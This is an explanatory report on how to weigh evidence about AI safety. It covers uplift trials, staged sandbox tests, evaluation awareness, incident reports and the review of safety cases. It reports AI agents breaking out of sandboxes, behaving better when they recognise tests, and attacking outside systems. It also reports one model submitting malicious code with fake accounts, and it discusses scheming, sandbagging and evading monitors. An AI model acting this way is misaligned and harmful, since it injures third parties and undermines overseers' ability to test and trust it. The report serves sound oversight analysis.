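The table shows ratings for four claims that someone might base on these trials. All four start at high certainty. Another rater could reasonably make different deductions.

| Claim | Evidence | Deductions | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers on their own projects | First developer trial | One level for the small number of programmers | Moderate |
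| Late-2025 AI tools saved programmers little or no time | Second developer trial | Two levels for risk of bias, one for imprecision | Very low |
| Mid-2025 models did not double novices' success in the laboratory | Active Site trial | Two levels for imprecision | Low |
| Late-2026 models do not materially help novice attackers | Active Site trial | Two levels for imprecision, at least one for indirectness | Very low |

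In the first developer trial, the whole interval indicates a slowdown, so it gives no reason to rate down the claim that AI slowed these programmers by some amount. But 246 tasks from 16 people are less informative about programmers in general than 246 tasks from 246 people would be. If the claim were that AI slowed the 16 programmers by at least 10%, the interval would extend below that threshold and the rating could fall again.

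METR believes that the people and tasks missing from the second trial made AI look less helpful than it was. This bias seriously weakens a claim that AI saved little time, but not a claim that it saved some time. The trial still does not establish that AI saved some time, because the intervals are too wide.

Dropout was less of a problem in the laboratory trial. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 13 from the AI group and 12 from the internet group, and the organisers counted them as failures. Four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. The organisers also relaxed the pass mark for one task after the sessions had ended, but they did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have been favouring either result. None of this seems serious enough to lower the rating.

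The evidence loses two levels for imprecision because the interval includes both a large increase and a large decrease. A regulator who cares only about increases might take off only one, although nine successes are very few to base a firm conclusion on.

Trials of this kind can provide only indirect evidence, because it would be unethical to ask volunteers to make something dangerous. Paid students in Boston may also behave differently from determined attackers. These differences can affect the result in either direction. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the work. But participants could not study at home or ask another person for help, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. An attacker with more time might learn to use the models better.

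The models have also changed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. For one step that required correct choices but no hands-on skill, the original analysis had recorded 4 people in the AI group as failing, while Rodriguez and colleagues counted 27. The models had often given bad advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. This undermines the reassuring interpretation that novices fail mainly because they lack practical experience, which no chatbot can supply. The trial was well run, but it is now only indirect evidence about the models people use.

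### Cost, delay and changing models

Trials take so long that the tested model will often be out of date by the time the results appear. ScholarPeer's *AI Research Trials Are Booming, But the Old Playbook Won't Work* (2026), an account of a policy brief from the Center for Global Development, puts the average length of an AI trial in economics at about 11 months, often longer than the tested model lasts. Active Site's sessions took only eight weeks, but the results appeared six months after the sessions ended. A company about to release a model usually has days or a few weeks to test it.

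Some researchers also doubt that statistical trials suit this subject. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Three of the five with AI completed the task at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The team concluded that people vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. They prefer to observe closely where people get stuck and how AI helps them get past it.

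That approach would have been useful at Active Site, where the notebooks showed errors that could not be seen in the success rates. But observation alone cannot establish how many people would have got past the same obstacle without AI. In the ten-person pilot, an expert also helped anyone who was stuck, so even its small comparison is hard to interpret.

One of the organisers of the Active Site study, writing for METR (2026), argues for more trials. The trial cost $1.9 million, between the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). Staffing was a larger obstacle, since the trial occupied four people for more than a year. Most of the experts and forecasters who had predicted the result were wrong. The trial also gave a first measure of how often novices succeed without AI, which had been a major point of dispute.

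The organiser accepts that running a trial for every release is infeasible, as four new frontier models came out during this trial alone. The organiser instead proposes running large trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean for real users, with companies relying on benchmarks in between. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is cheap. The plan depends on companies being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a trial finds a problem, which they cannot do once they have published the model's weights for anyone to download.

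Practitioners have suggested ways to shorten the work of running these trials. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run them, and the solutions it documents include shared libraries of standard tasks. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments for programmers, and fixed tasks that participants cannot choose. It also uses surveys, which are cheap, but its May survey (METR, 2026) warns that respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. For example, the programmers who were slower with AI believed they were faster.

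The proposal for regular trials seems the better answer for claims about misuse, where a wrong belief about what novices can do could cause serious harm. A trial would still not be a suitable requirement for a particular release. The critics are right that results go out of date, but findings that a model gave novices no help do so sooner, because a more capable successor may be the first to provide it. If the old model gave substantial help, a more capable successor with the same safeguards will probably help at least as much. A lawyer should therefore check the date and model version most carefully when a company cites a trial as reassurance.

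## Tests of model behaviour and records from real use

Randomised trials measure what people achieve with a model's help. Companies also make claims about what a model does on its own, for example that it will not deceive its users or exceed the permissions they gave it. These claims matter more now that many models work as agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Testers can stage situations that give a model the chance to misbehave, and investigators can collect reports of what models have done to real people and systems. In 2026 these two kinds of evidence sometimes supported opposite conclusions.

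### Staged tests

In a staged test, testers give the model an ordinary task that it could finish by breaking a rule, and count how often it does so. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit which files and networks a model can reach, and tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

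Violation rates depend on what the testers count. Anthropic's Siren test also uses weakened sandboxes. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. A lawyer who quotes a violation rate should therefore say which act it refers to.

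Because the scenarios are unusually tempting, the 3.1% does not estimate how often Mythos 5.2 misbehaves in ordinary work. It is more useful for comparing models in the same test, where Mythos 5.2's rate was about one-thirteenth of Mythos 5's. The cause of this improvement is uncertain. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are better at recognising tests.

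### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. UK AISI examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and described the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases in one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model may consider this possibility and reject it, or accept it and behave no differently, so the 96% does not measure the share of results that are invalid.

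Other published figures measure different things. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Institute for Security and Technology) cites an Anthropic figure for an earlier model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a figure in the Mythos 5.2 system card that Anthropic obtained by using interpretability tools to inspect the model's internal workings.

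| Model | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test | About 29% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which internal signs of awareness were linked to a choice the model made | 43% |
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release version | Runs of one UK AISI test in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

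On the measure that gave 43% for Mythos 5.2, the figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This is a much gentler rise in awareness than the tripling within a year that a reader might infer from the percentages alone.

cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is the information a decision maker most needs. If a model suspects a test every time but behaves the same way regardless, its results are still informative.

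In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment that directly measured the effect of test awareness. Two models were given a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) from 34% of attempts to 7%, but the rate for Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It used a single artificial environment, picked because an earlier experiment suggested it would be revealing. The result is reasonable evidence that awareness can make Fable 5.2 behave better, but it doesn't show how much awareness affected Anthropic's own tests.

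### Why a good result loses more than a bad one

Suppose, using invented figures, that when neither model recognises a test, a safe model passes it 95% of the time and an unsafe model 5% of the time. Suppose also that each model has a 60% chance of recognising the test, and that it behaves perfectly whenever it does. The unsafe model then passes 62% of the time, because it passes in the 60% of cases where it recognises the test and in 5% of the other 40%, which adds 2%.

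| Result | Probability if the model is safe | Probability if it is unsafe | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, no recognition | 95% | 5% | 19 in favour of safety |
| Fail, no recognition | 5% | 95% | 19 against safety |
| Pass, 60% chance of recognition | 98% | 62% | 1.6 in favour of safety |
| Fail, 60% chance of recognition | 2% | 38% | 19 against safety |

An official who starts at even odds that a model is safe should raise that probability to 95% after a pass if models cannot recognise the test, but only to 61% if there is a 60% chance that they recognise it. A failure should lower the probability to 5% in both cases, because in this example a model that recognises the test never fails it.

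Some models may behave worse if they believe that nothing is real. A developer could then dismiss a bad result by arguing that the model thought nobody would be hurt. UK AISI has data on this objection from July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack people outside a cybersecurity evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that wrongly decides its targets are simulated is dangerous to real people.

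Under GRADE, a rater could treat evaluation awareness as a risk of bias and consider its likely direction. This would justify rating down the evidence that a model behaves well by one or two levels, but would seldom justify rating down the evidence that a model can misbehave, because the likely bias works against that finding. Reviewers of the malaria trials did not rate down evidence for the same reason.

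### Why more trials do not solve the problem

In the invented example, testers could lengthen the test until it perfectly separated safe from unsafe models whenever the models did not recognise it. The unsafe model would still pass 60% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a pass would rise only from 1.6 to 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Adding more scenarios could not raise it further.

Extra scenarios are more useful if a model recognises only some of them as tests, because the others may reveal misbehaviour. But the measured rate will still be too low. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, and testers observe violations in 3% of scenarios. If it suspects a test in half the scenarios, its violation rate in the others is 6%. If it suspects a test in 90% of them, its violation rate in the rest is 30%. Running thousands more scenarios would narrow the confidence interval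 around 3%, but testers still wouldn't know whether the rate relevant to real use was closer to 6% or 30%.

Evaluators would learn more by running the same scenarios with and without a sentence announcing a test, or by reporting violation rates separately for transcripts with and without signs that the model was aware of being tested. Making scenarios more like ordinary work should also help. None of these methods is complete, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found significant rates of test awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes. UK AISI also calls evaluation awareness an important limitation of its own work.

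Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested does not explain all of the improvement since Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 showed less awareness than Mythos 5.2 (36% against 43%) but had almost the same violation rate in the weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 broke the rules in 39% of scenarios even though it was often aware of being tested. The awareness and violation figures come from different tests, so this is only a hint that better training also contributed.

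### What an incident report can prove

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

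A confirmed incident, like a confirmed red-team success, disproves a claim that a model cannot do something. Because the incident happened in real use, there is no dispute about whether the scenario was realistic or whether a test measured the right thing.

The report doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs. In the colonoscopy study that gave high-certainty evidence without a comparison group, researchers knew both how many bowels were perforated and how many people had the procedure. An incident report usually gives only the number of incidents, without the total number of tasks. Nineteen cases in 1,000 agent tasks would be alarming, but nineteen in a billion would mean that the behaviour was very rare or that the company had found very little of it.

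Published counts are also a poor way to compare companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, while OpenAI has published 19 cases. This does not show that OpenAI's agents misbehave about five times as often, because the companies may differ in how much work their agents do, how hard they look for problems and what they consider worth publishing.

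### Choosing a denominator

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations that had access to the open internet because of a misconfiguration, although the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations and training runs unrelated to cybersecurity, and found four in total.

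The first search found about 1 incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the second found about 1 per 120 million. The lower rate is not reassuring, because most transcripts in the larger set probably gave the model no opportunity to enter an outside system. A useful denominator would count only the occasions when it had one.

The UK AISI incident is unusual in that the total number of runs is known. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. The rate comes from a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The result is therefore direct evidence about the risk of running that evaluation,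 but only indirect evidence about the risk when customers use a model with its safeguards on.

### Who finds incidents and who discloses them

An outsider can count only the incidents that a company has noticed and chosen to disclose, unless a victim or an outside tester reports them first. A company may miss some incidents even when it searches for them. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found the set in August 2026 while assembling files to share with METR. It contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. An official who relied on the company's July disclosure would have counted three.

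A fall in the number of reports may mean that agents are behaving better, or that the company is searching or publishing less. A rise is equally ambiguous. Regulators should be careful not to punish a company merely for reporting more cases than its rivals, since that would reward the companies that search least. If a company doesn't explain how it searches and which cases it publishes, a rater has good reason to mark reporting bias as "strongly suspected". Legal duties to report incidents can reduce this bias, but a company can't report incidents it hasn't detected.

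Automated monitoring can find incidents that people miss, and the company can count how many tasks the monitoring covered. But UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Models may also be getting harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

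To interpret the number of recorded violations, a reader needs an estimate of how many the monitor misses. Ten recorded cases suggest about 20 violations in total if the monitor catches half of them, but about 100 if it catches a tenth. A company can estimate the share of violations the monitor catches by planting known ones and checking how many it flags, much as a red team uses a positive control.

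### How drug safety divides the work

Medicines regulators do not expect trials to find every harm. Even a trial with several thousand participants may easily miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. After approval, doctors and patients report suspected harms. Regulators treat these reports mainly as reasons for more careful study, because the cause is often uncertain and there is no reliable count of how many people took the medicine.

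In 1999, for example, US officials suspended the use of a rotavirus vaccine introduced the year before because of reports of a rare bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. Controlled studies then put the extra risk at roughly one case per 10,000 infants, a figure that officials could not have calculated from the reports alone.

AI policy is moving towards a similar division of labour. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that testing before release is still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It wants more weight on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

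The comparison with medicine has limits. AI companies replace their models quickly, so reports about any one model have little time to accumulate. Patients and doctors can usually report directly to a medicines regulator, but many records of an AI agent's actions belong to the company that runs it. Being in a trial cannot change how a drug behaves, so medicine has no close equivalent of evaluation awareness.

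AI companies can keep detailed logs of an agent's actions and search them later, which gives them an advantage over medicines regulators, who cannot re-examine every dose of a drug. Anthropic, for example, searched 481 million transcripts. Investigators can also recreate an incident many times in simulation. When Järviniemi and colleagues did this, they found similar problems in models from other companies, which a single incident report could not have shown.

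### When tests look clean and incidents still appear

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that it behaved about as well in tests as Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than all other earlier Claude models. The company also warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run of a later evaluation at the institute, in July. In that run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

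Good test results and a serious incident need not contradict each other. As the rule of three implies, a test of 1,000 scenarios with no failures is compatible with misbehaviour that is rare but still happens every day in a service that handles millions of tasks. The test was accurate in that case, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the model never misbehaves.

Rarity does not explain the UK AISI incident well, because the model misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs. The earlier tests may have lacked situations like the one in which it misbehaved, or the incident may have involved different safeguards. The model may also have behaved better in the tests because it recognised that it was being tested. An investigator can check the first two possibilities by comparing the setups. To check the third, the investigator can recreate the incident, vary how much reason the model has to suspect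 a test, and see whether its behaviour changes.

A rater should grade the clean tests and the incidents separately, because they support different claims. In the ratings below, staged tests start at high certainty as a convention.

| Claim | Main evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents can take harmful actions against outsiders without authorisation | Confirmed incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI | High |
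| Mythos 5.2 exceeds its permissions less often than Mythos 5 in real use | Staged test; one level off for evaluation awareness and one for indirectness | Low |
| Mythos 5.2 rarely exceeds its permissions in real use | Staged test; two levels off for evaluation awareness and one for indirectness | Very low |
| OpenAI's agents misbehave more often than Anthropic's | Published cases without comparable denominators | Very low |

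The comparison between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 loses only one level for test awareness because both models recognised tests to some extent, which probably removes part of the bias. Nothing similar reduces the bias in the claim that violations are rare.

A regulator or tester can act on an incident before anyone knows how common the behaviour is. After the July incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that UK AISI resumed most evaluation work about two months after disclosing the incident, once it had tightened internet access controls and begun monitoring evaluations as they ran.

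## Expert judgement and outside review of safety arguments

The developer is usually the first to argue from test scores, trials and incident reports that a system is safe enough to release. A safety case sets out this reasoning as a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation, rail and nuclear companies have long written safety cases, and AI companies have begun to. Outside experts can then judge whether the argument holds, and the official can weigh their verdict as further evidence.

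### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers commonly divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot cause severe harm". The evidence might be a set of test results. The argument is the reasoning for why those results are enough to establish the claim, and it is the part developers most easily leave out.

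*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) presents Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (roughly, knowing facts about its own deployment and being able to use them). It then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because the model performed poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. If both claims are true, the model could not cause severe harm by scheming.

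A reviewer checks whether the conclusion of a safety argument follows from its steps, and whether each step is true and supported by the evidence. Engineers call a doubt a defeater if it could overturn the conclusion. The developer should answer each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The review of DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a full review of this kind. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. As a result, they could not tell whether something missing from the published case was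 also missing from DeepMind's internal analysis.

The reviewers had trouble establishing what the safety case covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean its own staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. In the paper's abstract, DeepMind called the models "almost certainly incapable" of this kind of harm, but in the diagram of the argument it wrote that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which is a stronger claim and isn't limited to scheming. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research.

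The reviewers next looked for counterexamples to the first step. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. But in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, without anyone hiding anything. The reviewers also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a botched software release, though that is below their own $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could reply that an accident is not scheming, which would be a good defence of a claim about scheming but not of the broader claim in the diagram.

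The reviewers then rated the evidence on a five-category scale: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| The model did badly on the tests | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
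| The model lacks the ability | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The same results gave moderate support to a narrow claim about the tests and weak support to a broad claim about deployment. The tests mostly examined the model by itself, usually in a single session. A deployed model may have extra tools, stored memory and information from users, any of which could make up for a missing ability. The model might also have underperformed on the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and DeepMind offered no proof that it had not.

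The tests also provided less evidence than their number suggested. In nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They found two of the five stealth tests useful, one in which the model had to cover its tracks and one in which it had to get past an active monitor. They are not quite consistent about two others, which they treat as uninformative in one appendix and as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another.

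The reviewers' "moderate confirmation" means something different from GRADE's "moderate certainty". The reviewers' categories describe how strongly the evidence favours a claim over its denial, not how likely the claim is to be true. Someone who initially thought the claim very unlikely could accept that the evidence moderately confirms it and still think it false.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to correct for developers' tendency to believe their own arguments. Their long list of faults is therefore unsurprising, and they say the faults reflect the state of the field. They also praise DeepMind for stating its argument more openly than most developers do. The greater practical problem is that the review was slow. DeepMind meant its safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, but the review appeared almost a year after the case.

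### Why the reviewers published no likelihood ratios

The reviewers chose a category by asking how much more likely a test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They declined to publish their answers as likelihood ratios because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. More exact arithmetic also would not have settled the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results applied to real deployment.

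The overlap between tests could by itself have made a calculation very misleading. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a model is 1.5 times as likely to fail a situational-awareness test if it lacks the ability as if it has it. Eleven independent failures would give a combined ratio of 1.5¹¹, or about 86, while three would give 1.5³, or about 3.4. An official who started at even odds would end up 99% sure that the model lacks the ability if the tests were counted as eleven distinct ones, but only 77% sure if they were counted as three.

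The two team members who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them examine it from different angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful. The review recommends it only if time permits. The category labels avoid false precision, but a reader cannot tell how much stronger "moderate" is than "weak", or combine the label with a starting opinion.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

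Engineers have argued for years about whether to attach a probability to a whole safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, allow it only if the argument is first shown to be logically sound, with no credible doubt left that could change the conclusion. They then estimate confidence in the separate claims and combine the estimates.

A reviewer can cautiously combine their confidence in each step of a safety argument by adding up the doubts. Suppose they are 90% sure that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, and 80% sure that the model lacks at least one of them. The doubts are 10% and 20%, so the chance that at least one step is false is at most 30%, and the reviewer can be at least 70% sure that the model cannot cause severe harm. This holds whether or not the doubts are related. If they are independent, the minimum rises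 to 72% (0.9 × 0.8).

The method becomes less helpful as a safety case includes more claims. If a case rests on ten claims, each held with 95% confidence, the method guarantees only 50% confidence in the conclusion. A developer who needs a higher figure therefore has a reason to overstate confidence in individual claims or leave some out.

Graydon and Holloway (2017) are more sceptical. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they examined 12 proposed methods and showed, by altering the proposers' own examples, that the methods could produce implausible results. Proposers had usually supported their methods with an example that gave a sensible-looking answer, rather than with an experiment or historical record showing that the numbers could be trusted. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone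 uses them to help decide whether a critical system is safe enough to put into service, though they did not prove that such methods can never work.

The DeepMind case suggests why their caution is justified. A reviewer who had not thought of the CrowdStrike outage might be 90% sure of the first step. After thinking of it, the same reviewer might be only 40% sure, which would lower the guaranteed confidence in the conclusion from 70% to 20%. The formula is the same in both calculations, and the reviewer could not have used it to discover that a counterexample was missing.

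The two sides may not be far apart in practice, since Bloomfield also co-wrote the DeepMind review, which published no numbers. Numbers seem most useful inside a review, where they can help reviewers see which doubt matters most. They are risky as a headline figure, because a judge who reads "70% confidence" may take it for a measurement.

### How far experts agree

If a verdict depends on judgement, it matters whether another expert would have reached the same verdict. There is little evidence on this in AI safety. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well people and models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. People matched the experts' labels an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model did so 60% of the time.

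Guessing would match half the labels, so 77% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54, similar to the moderate agreement among raters in some of the GRADE studies. The model's 60% has a 95% interval from about 50% to 70%, so it is hard to distinguish from guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun of the test in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. For now, a regulator has little reason to let a model replace a human reviewer on such questions.

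*TASTE* measures agreement with other experts, who could all be wrong. It also concerns research proposals rather than finished safety cases, which may be easier or harder to judge. The DeepMind review gives one verdict per claim, so a reader cannot tell whether a second team would have chosen "weak" where the first chose "moderate".

Courts and agencies often choose experts by reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who was best, but their rankings were a poor guide to who did well. Relevant experience is still somewhat useful. On the DeepMind team, the members with more experience of AI, testing and safety engineering spotted more of the problems on a first reading.

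Structured elicitation is a family of procedures for getting better estimates from a group. In a common version, each expert makes a private estimate, sees and discusses the others' estimates and reasons, and then makes a second private estimate. An organiser averages the second estimates. This lets experts share information without having to agree in public with the most senior person.

Another version, Cooke's classical model, also tests the experts. They give ranges for quantities that the organiser already knows or soon will, and those who do well get more weight on the real question. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 such studies and found that the weighted answers usually beat a plain average on test questions held back for checking.

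There is no record of AI catastrophes against which to test reviewers' judgement. Organisers could ask reviewers to predict results that will arrive within months, such as the outcome of an uplift trial or a new model's score on an evaluation. Most of the experts who forecast the outcome of the Active Site trial were wrong, and it is useful to know whether a panel makes such errors before relying on it. Accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to rare disasters, but it is better evidence of a reviewer's judgement than a list of publications.

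### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The DeepMind reviewers worked from a published paper. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on far more access, but readers can check much less of it. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

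METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

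Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

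### Rating a conclusion whose grounds are withheld

A rater should separate the claims supported by public evidence from those that depend on METR's word. Three claims in the assessment deserve different grades.

The claim that progress has sped up at all has the best public support, since every published estimate of the speed-up is above 1. But benchmarks measure real research only indirectly, so moderate certainty seems about right. The claim that progress is at least twice as fast deserves low certainty, because the interval extends well below 2. The claim that AI caused most of the speed-up deserves very low certainty on the public evidence alone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that METR's reasons for believing it have been redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.

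METR's verdict is still evidence, like a witness's testimony. Suppose, using invented numbers, that METR would attribute the speed-up to AI 80% of the time if AI was the main cause and 30% of the time if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, which would raise an official's probability that AI was the main cause from 50% to about 73%. Nobody has measured how often METR is right about such questions. If METR would reach the same verdict whatever it saw, the verdict would not be evidence, however much secret material METR had read.

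METR's record suggests that it is willing to challenge Anthropic's claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

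The direction of any bias is harder to judge. A finding of rapid acceleration is awkward for a company that promises caution, so Anthropic's acceptance of it is more credible. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a company whose research is speeding up.

Outside access did reveal how close one of Anthropic's estimates was to a threshold, which the public could not have found out. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's public August report said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence may still have been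 accurate.

Others are already building on METR's published figure. Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, software must be improving two to three times as fast, because computing power also contributes to progress. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times to allow for ideas becoming harder to find, and calls the estimate very uncertain. Because the calculation squares the software speed-up, a modest error in METR's estimate would become a large one in Cotra's. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, though such self-reports proved unreliable in METR's first trial with programmers.

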